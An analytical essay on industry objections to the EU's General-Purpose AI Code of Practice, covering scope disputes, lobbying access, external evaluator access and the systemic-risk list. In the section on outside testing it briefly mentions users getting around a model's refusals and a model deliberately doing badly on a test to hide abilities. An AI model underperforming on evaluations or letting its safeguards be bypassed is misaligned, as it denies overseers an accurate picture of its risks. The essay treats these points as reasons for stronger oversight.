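# Industry objections to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI during its drafting

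## The Code of Practice and the campaign against its drafts

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that shows developers how to comply with part of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The Code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. During the drafting, Meta, Google, Microsoft and many trade associations complained that the drafts went further than the Act.

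### The Act and the Code

The AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. Every provider must document its model for the authorities, pass information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and ensure cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) call the Act's obligations "high-level", meaning that companies can meet them by different technical means.

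Article 56 of the Act provides for a code of practice to fill in the detail. It makes the AI Office (the Commission unit that supervises providers) and the AI Board (which has one representative from each member state) responsible for ensuring that the code covers at least the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Providers that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that they meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission could go further and approve the Code through an implementing act,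 which would give it general validity across the EU.

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. It had selected the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups from interested independent experts, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These thirteen people wrote the text, and participants commented on each version in meetings or in writing. The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned. The final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The Act's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was to follow a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now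 available* (2025).

The second draft provoked most of the early protest, partly because companies could now see what signing might require of them. In *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli described the first draft as a raw attempt, full of open questions. The second was twice as long, attached performance indicators to each measure, and set deadlines for certain actions.

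### Objections from December to July

CCIA Europe, a Brussels association that lobbies for technology companies, responded in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) on the day the second draft appeared. It complained that the experts had revived ideas "explicitly rejected" by the EU's legislators, such as mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. It also objected to the pace. Participants had only ten days to review the first draft, and the experts then took about two weeks to deal with hundreds of responses.

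On 17 January 2025 eight digital-sector lobby groups sent the Commission a joint statement warning of extra requirements "not foreseen in the scope of the EU AI Act", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, makes the same complaint under the heading "Scope Creep". It also argues that the burden would reach carmakers, banks and drug companies that fine-tune models for their own use.

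On 4 February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's new head of global policy, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" at a Meta event in Brussels, according to *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (Stieffatre, 2025), which cited Bloomberg. Euronews quoted him more fully in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (Kroet, 2025). He criticised "rules that go beyond the AI Act in ways that are, frankly, unworkable", and added that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood. The same month, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction", as GZERO Media reported in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

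Kaplan's sentence combines two complaints, that measures go beyond the law and that they are technically impossible to carry out. These need separate answers because either can be true without the other. Most of the later letters also combine them.

The companies also lobbied in private. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that oppose corporate influence on policy, obtained some of the lobbying papers, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft told member states that its requirements went beyond the Act's scope, and used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be removed from the list of mandatory risks.

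The Commission's political leadership responded in a conciliatory tone. At the AI summit in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against regulation that would "strangle" the industry. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised at the summit that the Code would not create "any extra burden", Corporate Europe Observatory reported. Around the same time, the Commission withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive, a separate law on compensation for harm. According to GZERO Media, Virkkunen denied that US pressure had caused the softer line and said the aim was to encourage innovation and investment. Her promise about the Code was ambiguous. It could have meant no burden beyond the Act's, in which case the Commission had accepted the industry's own standard, or no new work for companies at all, which would have been impossible for any useful code.

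The third draft, in March, satisfied few people. CCIA Europe saw "limited progress", and DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, found the text "somewhat improved" but said it still went beyond the Act, as Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. Two other groups in the same article complained that the draft was too weak. A newspaper publishers' association wondered whether no code might be better, because the copyright rules had become so weak, and the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected that providers could still treat serious risks to fundamental rights as optional.

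Around the start of April, national digital associations published an open letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). They called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step and asked for a lighter text in line with the Commission's new simplification policy. Agence Europe counted twelve associations in *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, but two published copies of the letter each list fifteen. The lists differ in one name. The copy in Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* includes Danish Entrepreneurs, while the other includes France's Numeum.

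The US government also objected to the Code at the end of April. Its Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission that the Code was excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the Act, Corporate Europe Observatory noted, citing Bloomberg. A Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving the letter, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. On 26 May ten associations, among them CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and the Business Software Alliance, asked for a final text that was "significantly simpler, less prescriptive and in line with the AI Act". Their statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*, objected mainly to mandatory third parties in risk assessment, complex reporting and some of the copyright measures.

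DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association representing more than 45,000 businesses, signed neither the April letter nor the May statement. Its paper of 4 June, *Digital simplification package* (2025), instead objected to burdens in the AI Act itself, which no redraft of the Code could remove. The association wanted the EU to exempt general-purpose models already on the market until their providers changed them significantly. It also wanted a clear rule that a company adapting someone else's model becomes a provider only if the result is a new general-purpose model.

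On 3 July, in the last appeal before the Code was published, the chief executives of 46 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, including the duties for general-purpose models. The companies included Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025). They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and that they had to prepare for duties a month away when the Code had "yet to be released", as Out-Law News quoted them. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attributed that delay partly to mounting criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. If they are right, US technology companies helped cause the delay that European companies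 then cited as a reason for a pause.

The Commission refused to move the Act's legal deadlines but said that the Code might not apply until the end of 2025, as Reuters reported in *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025). A week later, the Commission published the Code's final text. CCIA Europe, in *AI Act* (2025), acknowledged that the safety measures were now clearer but repeated that key measures exceeded the Act's agreed scope. Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the Code, and again said that it included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

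### The scope objection

This objection outlived every redraft. Put in order, the reasoning behind it runs as follows.

1. The Code exists to show how providers can meet duties that are already in the Act.
2. A measure that the Act does not require cannot do that. It creates a new duty.
3. Only the EU's legislators, the Parliament and the Council of member states, may create new duties. Experts appointed by the Commission may not.
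4. The drafts contain measures that the Act does not require.
5. The chairs should therefore remove those measures.

Hardly anyone disputed the first and third steps of the argument. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes a passage in which the final Code describes itself as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones". The rest of the argument depends on the word "require", which industry used in two senses.

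The weak form of the objection is that the Act does not spell the measure out. Eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe made this argument in a detailed paper of 1 April 2025, which circulated with *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. They wrote that the Act "does not expressly require" independent assessors, and they wanted the provision deleted. DOT Europe made the same kind of objection when it complained that third-party assessment was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself".

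The Act's silence on a measure is poor evidence here, because the Act is silent about nearly everything that a code would contain. In an example from Caroli, the first draft asked providers to review their safety frameworks once a year and the second asked for a review every six months, while the Act mentions no interval. Under the weak form of the objection, both intervals were out of bounds, and so was any other. A code that passed this test would only repeat the Act, so it could not be more precise than the Act. Yet the associations also wanted precision. The same eight insisted that measures in the Code "should be predictable and concrete", and CCIA asked for "far greater precision" in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project.

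A more reasonable test is whether a measure helps carry out a duty in the Act and falls on the party that owes that duty. Some of the drafting failed this test. Measure 10.5 of the second draft asked providers to ensure that downstream companies building on their models evaluated those models as rigorously as the providers had. The Act gives downstream companies only a role in sharing information. Caroli, who thought the Code worth having and defended much else in the draft, concluded that the measure amounted to a new obligation for these companies and should be removed. The industry's objection therefore had some basis, although "beyond the Act" became a label for very different kinds of measures.

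The strong form of the argument is that legislators considered a measure and rejected it. CCIA Europe claimed this of third-party assessment, and the unsigned paper in the German register refers to ideas "debated and rejected" during the legislative process. A rejection is much better evidence of what legislators intended than silence is, but the claim needs a record of what they rejected, and CCIA Europe's December statement cites none. Even such a record would not be enough, because legislators may decline to make a practice compulsory for every provider and still allow it in a voluntary code as one way of fulfilling a general duty. The argument therefore has to be assessed separately for each measure.

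In July, a group of members of the European Parliament protested that the Code's final text narrowed the Act, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The group included Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, and Axel Voss. They were concerned with risk assessment and public transparency, so their protest does not show what Parliament thought about outside assessors, but it does make it hard to believe that the Code departed from the legislative bargain in only one direction.

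### Whether signing leaves a company worse off

Signing the Code is voluntary, but industry groups argued that if it demanded more than the Act, signatories would take on extra work while competitors that did not sign did only what the law required. The Disruptive Competition Project warned after the third draft that this would defeat the Code's purpose, and CCIA Europe said of the final text that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories".

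Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, disagreed. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), they argued that a provider outside the Code still has to comply with the Act. It must choose its own assessment methods and safeguards and then show that they are as effective as the Code's, which takes extensive work. They added that an American court might treat a refusal to follow the Code as evidence of negligence if a model later caused harm, but they cited no case for this prediction. Their point about proof is better supported. The European Commission states on its list of signatories that xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, "will have to demonstrate compliance" on transparency and copyright by other adequate means.

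CCIA Europe was considering the work of carrying out the Code's measures, while Nemitz and Oueslati were considering the work of proving compliance without them. Which is greater depends on how strictly the AI Office treats the alternatives. If it measures every alternative against the Code, companies save little work by staying out, but if it accepts something much lighter, CCIA Europe was right. Companies had to decide whether to sign in July 2025, a year before enforcement was due to begin, so neither side could cite an actual case.

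Companies could refuse to sign the Code, which also gave them leverage while it was still being drafted. CCIA Europe had warned in December that developers' adherence was "seriously at risk" without major improvements. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that some in the EU judged the Code's success by whether Big Tech signed, and so had invited companies to use the threat of refusal to weaken it. Caroli, however, thought that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy and would remain an empty exercise. She also pointed out that the Act allowed the Commission's AI Office to set the rules itself if no code was ready by August 2025.

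### Access to the drafters

Each camp believed the other had more influence. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google told the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google had a case on numbers, as Caroli estimated that industry made up roughly 20 percent of participants and considered the imbalance a real weakness of the process.

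The campaigners noted that providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and that fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Some 350 other organisations, including European businesses and civil society groups, had no access to these workshops. In the large meetings, they submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted for one another's questions. They could not unmute themselves and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. The campaigners' sources said the organisers never circulated the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to do so. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible by then.

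This account comes from groups that campaign against Big Tech's influence, and it relies heavily on anonymous participants. However, the provider workshops at its centre are not in doubt, because the Commission announced them itself. The Commission explained that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code and that the workshops would inform each round of drafting. That reason is defensible, because the chairs needed to know what the companies could do. But when the campaigners published their findings, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This fits badly with the Commission's own explanation, since the workshops gave providers a channel that the others lacked. And because the chairs wrote the text, talking to them probably gave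 providers more influence than a majority in the plenary would have.

The campaigners also raised concerns about the outside consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, which led the consortium, had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud, and the think tank CEPS had several of the large providers as corporate members. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

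On 30 June Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a small number of leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. After publication the protesting members of Parliament asked the Commission how it could consider due process safeguarded. According to Andrews, they wrote that Parliament had had no say on significant late changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". Neither account names the companies or provides documentary evidence, and Andrews reported no reply from the Commission. If the allegation is true, it is more serious than the complaints about the workshops, because written feedback had closed on 30 March and these companies would have had a chance to react to wording that no other participant had seen.

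## Testing by outside evaluators

From the first draft of the Code to the last, industry objected to external assessment, in which qualified people independent of the provider evaluate a model's risks. The first draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. According to the draft, the tests were meant to make risk assessments more accurate and to give outsiders some assurance about the results. A provider with excellent staff can plausibly say that it needs no help with accuracy, but it can't give independent assurance about its own model.

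### The second draft

In December 2024 the chairs narrowed the requirement. Measure 16.1 of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required signatories to use outside assessors before release only for systemic risks where they could not show that their model posed no more risk than models with systemic risk already on the EU market, or where they lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk themselves. The second condition covered, for example, assessments that depended on sensitive national security information.

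A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment, but had to explain the lack of an outside assessment in its Model Report, which tells the AI Office how the provider assessed and reduced a model's risks. A provider could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in the report. The chairs wrote in their notes that providers feared a de facto pre-approval regime. They pointed out that the results were due only with the Model Report, at the time of release, and that providers did not have to follow the assessors' recommendations.

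Under Measure 16.2, providers of closed models were to give outside assessors "secure and non-restrictive access" to a model after its release, and a proposed performance indicator set a limit of 30 days from a formal request. Providers also had to create a safe harbour protecting assessors from legal or financial consequences if they acted in good faith and kept to agreed rules. Another indicator would have let assessors publish their findings 60 days after notifying the provider.

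Measure 10.9 committed signatories to "working towards" grey-box and white-box access for more evaluators, after weighing the benefits against the risk to the model's security, but set no deadline. Evaluators with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them examine part of the model's internals, and white-box access lets them examine all of the internals, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

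### The providers' joint paper

A group of providers responded in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a seven-page document that is marked confidential but is public because Google Germany filed it in the German parliament's lobby register. Google Germany's register entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), records that the company sent the paper to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport on 25 February 2025. The paper does not name the companies that endorsed it, so it is unclear which providers besides Google held this position.

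The providers called the access rules in Measures 10.9 and 16.2 "a red line". They argued that such access could create security vulnerabilities, endanger intellectual property and conflict with the Code's rules on protecting models. They wanted to limit outsiders to an API, which lets other software send queries to a model and receive answers. They also wanted to decide whether to publish the test results.

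The providers overstated Measure 10.9 when they wrote that the draft "requires" grey-box and white-box access. It asked only for progress towards such access, subject to security. Their complaint about Measure 16.2 was fairer, because the chairs had not explained how access could be both "non-restrictive" and subject to safeguards against misuse.

On Measure 16.1, the providers asked for two changes. They wanted external assessment to be optional, and they wanted to join the chairs' two conditions with "and" instead of "or". The Code would then have encouraged external assessment only if both of these held:

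1. The provider had insufficient internal expertise or information to assess the risk effectively.
2. The provider could not give sufficient evidence that the model posed no additional risk beyond that of models with systemic risk already on the EU market.

They also suggested that only a "substantial" additional risk should count. Replacing "or" with "and" would have meant that the Code did not even encourage a well-staffed provider to have a new model checked by outside evaluators, however dangerous the model was. The companies that build the most capable models presumably employ many of the people who know how to test them, so they would rarely have met the first condition.

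### What the Act says about external testing

The legal case against the measure rests on two passages of the Act. Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, does not say that outsiders must take part. Recital 114, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

Microsoft made the argument most fully in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It sent this paper to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to another lobby register entry, Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Microsoft read the recital as letting providers choose between internal and external testing. The chairs instead took it to mean that external testing is appropriate in some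 cases and unnecessary in others, and they presented Measure 16.1 as a description of those cases.

The chairs' reading is more persuasive. The words "as appropriate" would add little if a provider could always choose internal testing, and they suggest a standard that someone other than the provider can apply. A recital is also weak support for either side, and the joint paper calls recitals "non-binding" when it objects to the draft's preambles. But Microsoft's argument counts against a rule that requires external testing of every model, because such a rule would leave no case in which internal testing was enough. The measure is therefore defensible only if providers can use its exceptions in practice.

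Neither the joint paper nor Microsoft's paper repeats CCIA Europe's unsourced claim that legislators had rejected mandatory third-party assessment. The omission in the joint paper is telling because the providers use this kind of argument against Measure 10.5, on evaluation by downstream companies, where they write that legislators discussed liability for downstream activities at length and "ultimately rejected" it.

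### Whether outside testing is practical

Critics also doubted that enough qualified assessors existed. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which Google sent to the German finance ministry in February 2025, warned that mandatory assessments could create "bottlenecks". Assessors were still scarce in August 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* found that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards could make their methods inconsistent. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in that conclusion, but the chairs also took the problem seriously and let providers proceed if they could not find a qualified assessor.

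An exception of that kind addresses the shortage directly. Making all external assessment optional would probably prolong it, since evaluators have little reason to invest in staff and secure facilities if their main clients are not required to hire them.

The security objection is stronger, because each person with access to a model's weights creates another way to steal them. The second draft itself told providers to limit the number of people with direct access. However, evaluators can study a model's internals without taking a copy away, either by working on the provider's premises or by receiving selected internal data through a secured interface. The risk of theft therefore justifies strict access controls, but it doesn't show that ordinary queries are enough for evaluators.

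Outside evaluators often can't measure a model's risks by testing the released version, because its safeguards hide some of its abilities. A model that refuses to discuss how to make a pathogen may still contain the information, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. To measure that risk, evaluators need a version of the model without the safeguards. They may also need to see its internal workings to tell whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

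Supporters of mandatory assessment also argued that it would build trust. The European think tank interface (2025) wrote that stringent third-party assessments protect the integrity of safety processes and provide the assurance that European innovation needs. It wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, which would partly address the complaint about missing standards. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, instead stresses the expertise of state evaluators, who can draw on national security knowledge that companies lack.

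Outside evaluators are needed for their expertise mainly on certain risks, and the joint paper accepted a version of this argument. Trust is a reason to use them for every risk, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a financial interest in finding it safe, however good its scientists are. The main weakness of the providers' proposal is that it treated a lack of expertise as the only reason to bring in outsiders. Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, especially if they depend on the provider for payment and future access. To reduce this problem, the second draft asked for conflict-of-interest policies and contracts that protected the assessors' impartiality.

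### The third draft and Microsoft's amendments

In March 2025 the chairs made external assessment the default. Measure II.11.1 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required it for all the systemic risks that a provider had identified. The measure exempted models "safely derived" from an earlier safe model, and models at least as safe as another model with systemic risk that was already on the market and that the provider knew well. To qualify for the second exemption, a model could not score higher than the existing model on any relevant benchmark, add capabilities or create new risk scenarios.

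A provider had to make its best efforts to find an assessor, for example through a public call open for at least two weeks. If it found nobody, it had to treat the missing assessment as a possible source of additional risk when deciding whether the model was acceptable.

Outside observers disagreed about whether the rule had become stricter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought that providers would find it harder to exempt themselves. *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, from the German think tank cep, complained that the chairs had "severely restricted" external audits, which it said favoured dominant companies because they can more easily run internal ones. The rule was stricter for providers of clearly more capable models, who had less room than before to argue for an exemption. But a provider whose model merely matched existing ones no longer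 needed outside assessors, even if it lacked the expertise to assess the risks itself.

The chairs also made concessions, which they explained in their notes. They gave providers a grace period until November 2025 to find an evaluator, because participants still thought the field of evaluators was too immature. They let providers refuse an evaluator who would not protect trade secrets, even if that left them without one. They also clarified that the AI Office did not have to be the one to assess a model before release.

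The chairs dropped the phrase "non-restrictive access" for testing after release and said an API was sufficient. Measure II.11.2 asked providers to set up a research programme with free API credits for non-commercial work on systemic risks. This gave providers the method of access they had demanded, but the API also had to offer model versions without certain safeguards. Researchers who followed the rules had to wait at most 30 days to publish, unless publication would significantly increase systemic risk.

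The concession did not cover testing before release. For that, the draft referred to Measure II.4.11, which set standards for the qualifications, access and resources of both internal and external evaluators. Microsoft said this measure still emphasised grey-box and white-box access.

In its April paper, Microsoft asked the chairs to make Measures II.11.1 and II.11.2 optional. Under its proposal, the Code would encourage external assessment before release only if the model posed risks beyond those of existing models, the provider lacked the internal expertise to assess them, and the provider could find qualified assessors. The first two conditions are almost the same as those in the joint paper, so the chairs' redraft had not changed Microsoft's position on the central point. Elsewhere in the April paper, Microsoft asked the chairs to remove Measure II.11.1, but that passage is about evaluating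 whole AI systems and may cite the wrong measure.

Microsoft wanted Measure II.4.11 to allow a freer choice of methods instead of emphasizing grey-box and white-box access. For example, outside experts could contribute to the provider's own tests or earn bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. These methods are useful, but they leave the provider in control of the tests or reveal problems only after release. Microsoft had a better case against requiring evaluators to have fixed qualifications, such as a PhD. It argued that there were no standards yet for judging evaluators' skill and that early rules could exclude capable people.

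### The final text

The final Safety and Security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), keeps external evaluation as the default. Under its Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own staff. They do so as part of the full risk assessment that comes before release. The provider repeats this assessment if its case for the model's safety weakens, and normally every six months for its most capable models, but it need not redo work that is still valid. A signatory can go without external evaluators in two cases:

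- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.** It must create no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no other known feature that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have passed through the Code's full assessment. The provider must also know it in detail and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.
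- **The provider fails to appoint a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

In both cases the provider has to justify in its Model Report the lack of an external evaluator. The grace period does not appear in the appendix.

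Evaluators are entitled to "adequate access". Where appropriate, this includes the model's activations (the values it computes internally), its gradients (which show how changes to those values or to the weights would affect the output) and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). It also includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The provider must supply relevant information, computing power, engineering support and enough time. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks.

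The appendices don't use the terms grey-box and white-box, but activations and gradients are parts of a model's internals, so the final text crosses the providers' red line whenever access to them is appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a provider can't refuse access merely because it prefers to. It can take security measures, including background checks on people who could read unreleased weights.

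Under Measure 3.5, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Providers can grant access through an API, on their premises or on their own hardware, or by letting anyone download the model. Providers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, although the joint paper had asked for full discretion over publication. In July, CCIA Europe still cited external evaluations as an example of "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" safety measures.

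### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a provider is about to release a model more capable than any on the EU market. The model is much better at hacking than its predecessors, but it poses no greater risk of manipulating people than the provider's previous model, which meets the criteria for a safe reference model. The provider employs experts on both risks.

| Rules | Hacking | Manipulation | If the provider finds no evaluator |
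|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Needs outside assessors, because the provider can't rule out additional risk | Needs none | Relies on its own assessment and explains why |
| Third draft | Needs outside assessors | Needs outside assessors, because the exception compares whole models | Counts the gap as possible additional risk and explains it |
| Joint paper | No requirement or encouragement, because the provider has its own experts | No requirement or encouragement | No consequence |
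| Final text | Needs outside evaluators | Needs none | Counts the gap as added uncertainty and explains it |

The third draft was the most demanding for this provider, and the final text returned to judging each risk separately. The joint paper proposed that any assessor the provider chose to invite would work through an API, while under the final text, evaluators testing for hacking could also expect a version of the model that did not refuse to write attack code, if one existed, along with its chains of thought.

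The provider would have to allow eight weeks for a public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing. The exception for failed searches also gives providers an incentive to offer poor terms, because they may then attract no evaluators and can release the model based on their own tests alone. A provider must justify the failed search to the AI Office, so the value of the rule depends on how critically the AI Office reviews these explanations.

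## The risk list, safety reports and security rules

How much testing a provider must do, alone or with outside evaluators, depends first on which risks it must test for. The second draft named five that every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight over autonomous models. The final text names four. It drops discrimination but keeps manipulation, although companies objected to both in almost the same words.

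The third draft required providers to define measurable risk tiers for every risk on the list, including at least one tier they considered unacceptable. Tiers were optional for other risks.

### Risks of the model and risks of the product

The companies' argument starts from the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system. The model is the trained network. A system is a product that someone builds around the model, with an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps access to a customer's data. The Act regulates systems separately from models.

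Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to assess loan applications. Whether the bank treats some ethnic groups unfairly depends partly on the model, but also on the instructions the bank gives it, the score needed for a loan and whether an employee reviews the refusals. The model's provider may know none of these things, so it can't measure the harm the finished product will do.

That argument is sound for measuring the final harm, but it is a weak reason not to test the model at all. A provider can give its model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. The results won't predict how many people the bank will wrongly refuse, but they can reveal a bias that other products built on the model may inherit. The European Commission's second draft allowed for this difference. One of its criteria for choosing risks was that providers could meaningfully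 assess them, and it noted that providers might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.

Some companies wanted to keep products out of the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for evaluations and safeguards that providers could carry out "exclusively at the model layer". Testing only the model would have underestimated some dangers, because a model that can run programs and correct its own mistakes is likely to be a better hacker than the same model answering single questions.

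The European Commission's third draft required evaluations to take account of the systems that others could foreseeably build the model into. It no longer obliged providers to collect information about those systems through their licences, because the chairs wanted to give providers "flexible options". The final chapter also treats foreseeable systems as part of assessing the model.

### Discrimination

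The providers' joint paper of February 2025, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, argued for removing large-scale discrimination from the list. It said discrimination was not specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and depended so heavily on product decisions that it was "especially difficult to measure at the model layer".

The first reason was the better one. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. However, the same definition includes harm to fundamental rights, and CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. These passages are compatible if some large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic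 risk and some doesn't, which was a reason to narrow the entry rather than delete it.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Google and Microsoft had coordinated their positions because their requests were worded identically. The joint paper contains the same request, so the companies probably worked from a shared text. The campaigners also wrote that the tech giants "got their way", but according to the joint paper, the chairs had themselves suggested the removal in the open questions on their feedback form. If so, the chairs already had doubts about the entry before they received the paper, though they might still have kept it without the companies' pressure.

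In March 2025, the third draft moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with threats to privacy, democratic processes and the environment. The chairs said they had focused the mandatory list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious but thought other parts of the Act and other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better. They did not say that providers could not measure discrimination in a model.

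Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Commissioner Virkkunen that assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Civil society organisations sent Virkkunen an open letter with similar complaints, Corporate Europe Observatory reported. They also worried about child sexual abuse material and privacy violations, and opposed leaving the assessment solely to the companies that build products on the models.

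The third draft required providers to assess a risk outside the mandatory list if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, so "entirely voluntary" was an overstatement. Providers also had to describe their search for such risks in the Model Report. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities was probably a bigger obstacle. The chairs had shortened the list to concentrate on such risks, so a provider could cite their reasoning to justify ignoring discrimination.

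The final text did not put discrimination back on the mandatory list, but it gave providers a fuller procedure for finding other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must list possible systemic risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. The European Commission's final chapter gives non-discrimination as an example. Providers then analyse the possible risks and decide which are systemic. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind and take no further steps.

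### Manipulation

The joint paper did not object to manipulation in the same way. It welcomed the second draft's narrower heading, "Large-scale, harmful manipulation", as an improvement on the first draft's "Persuasion and Manipulation". Two months later, with discrimination off the list, Microsoft asked the chairs to make manipulation optional too. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities, depended on the product and was "especially difficult to measure at the model level". The joint paper had made this argument about discrimination in almost the same words.

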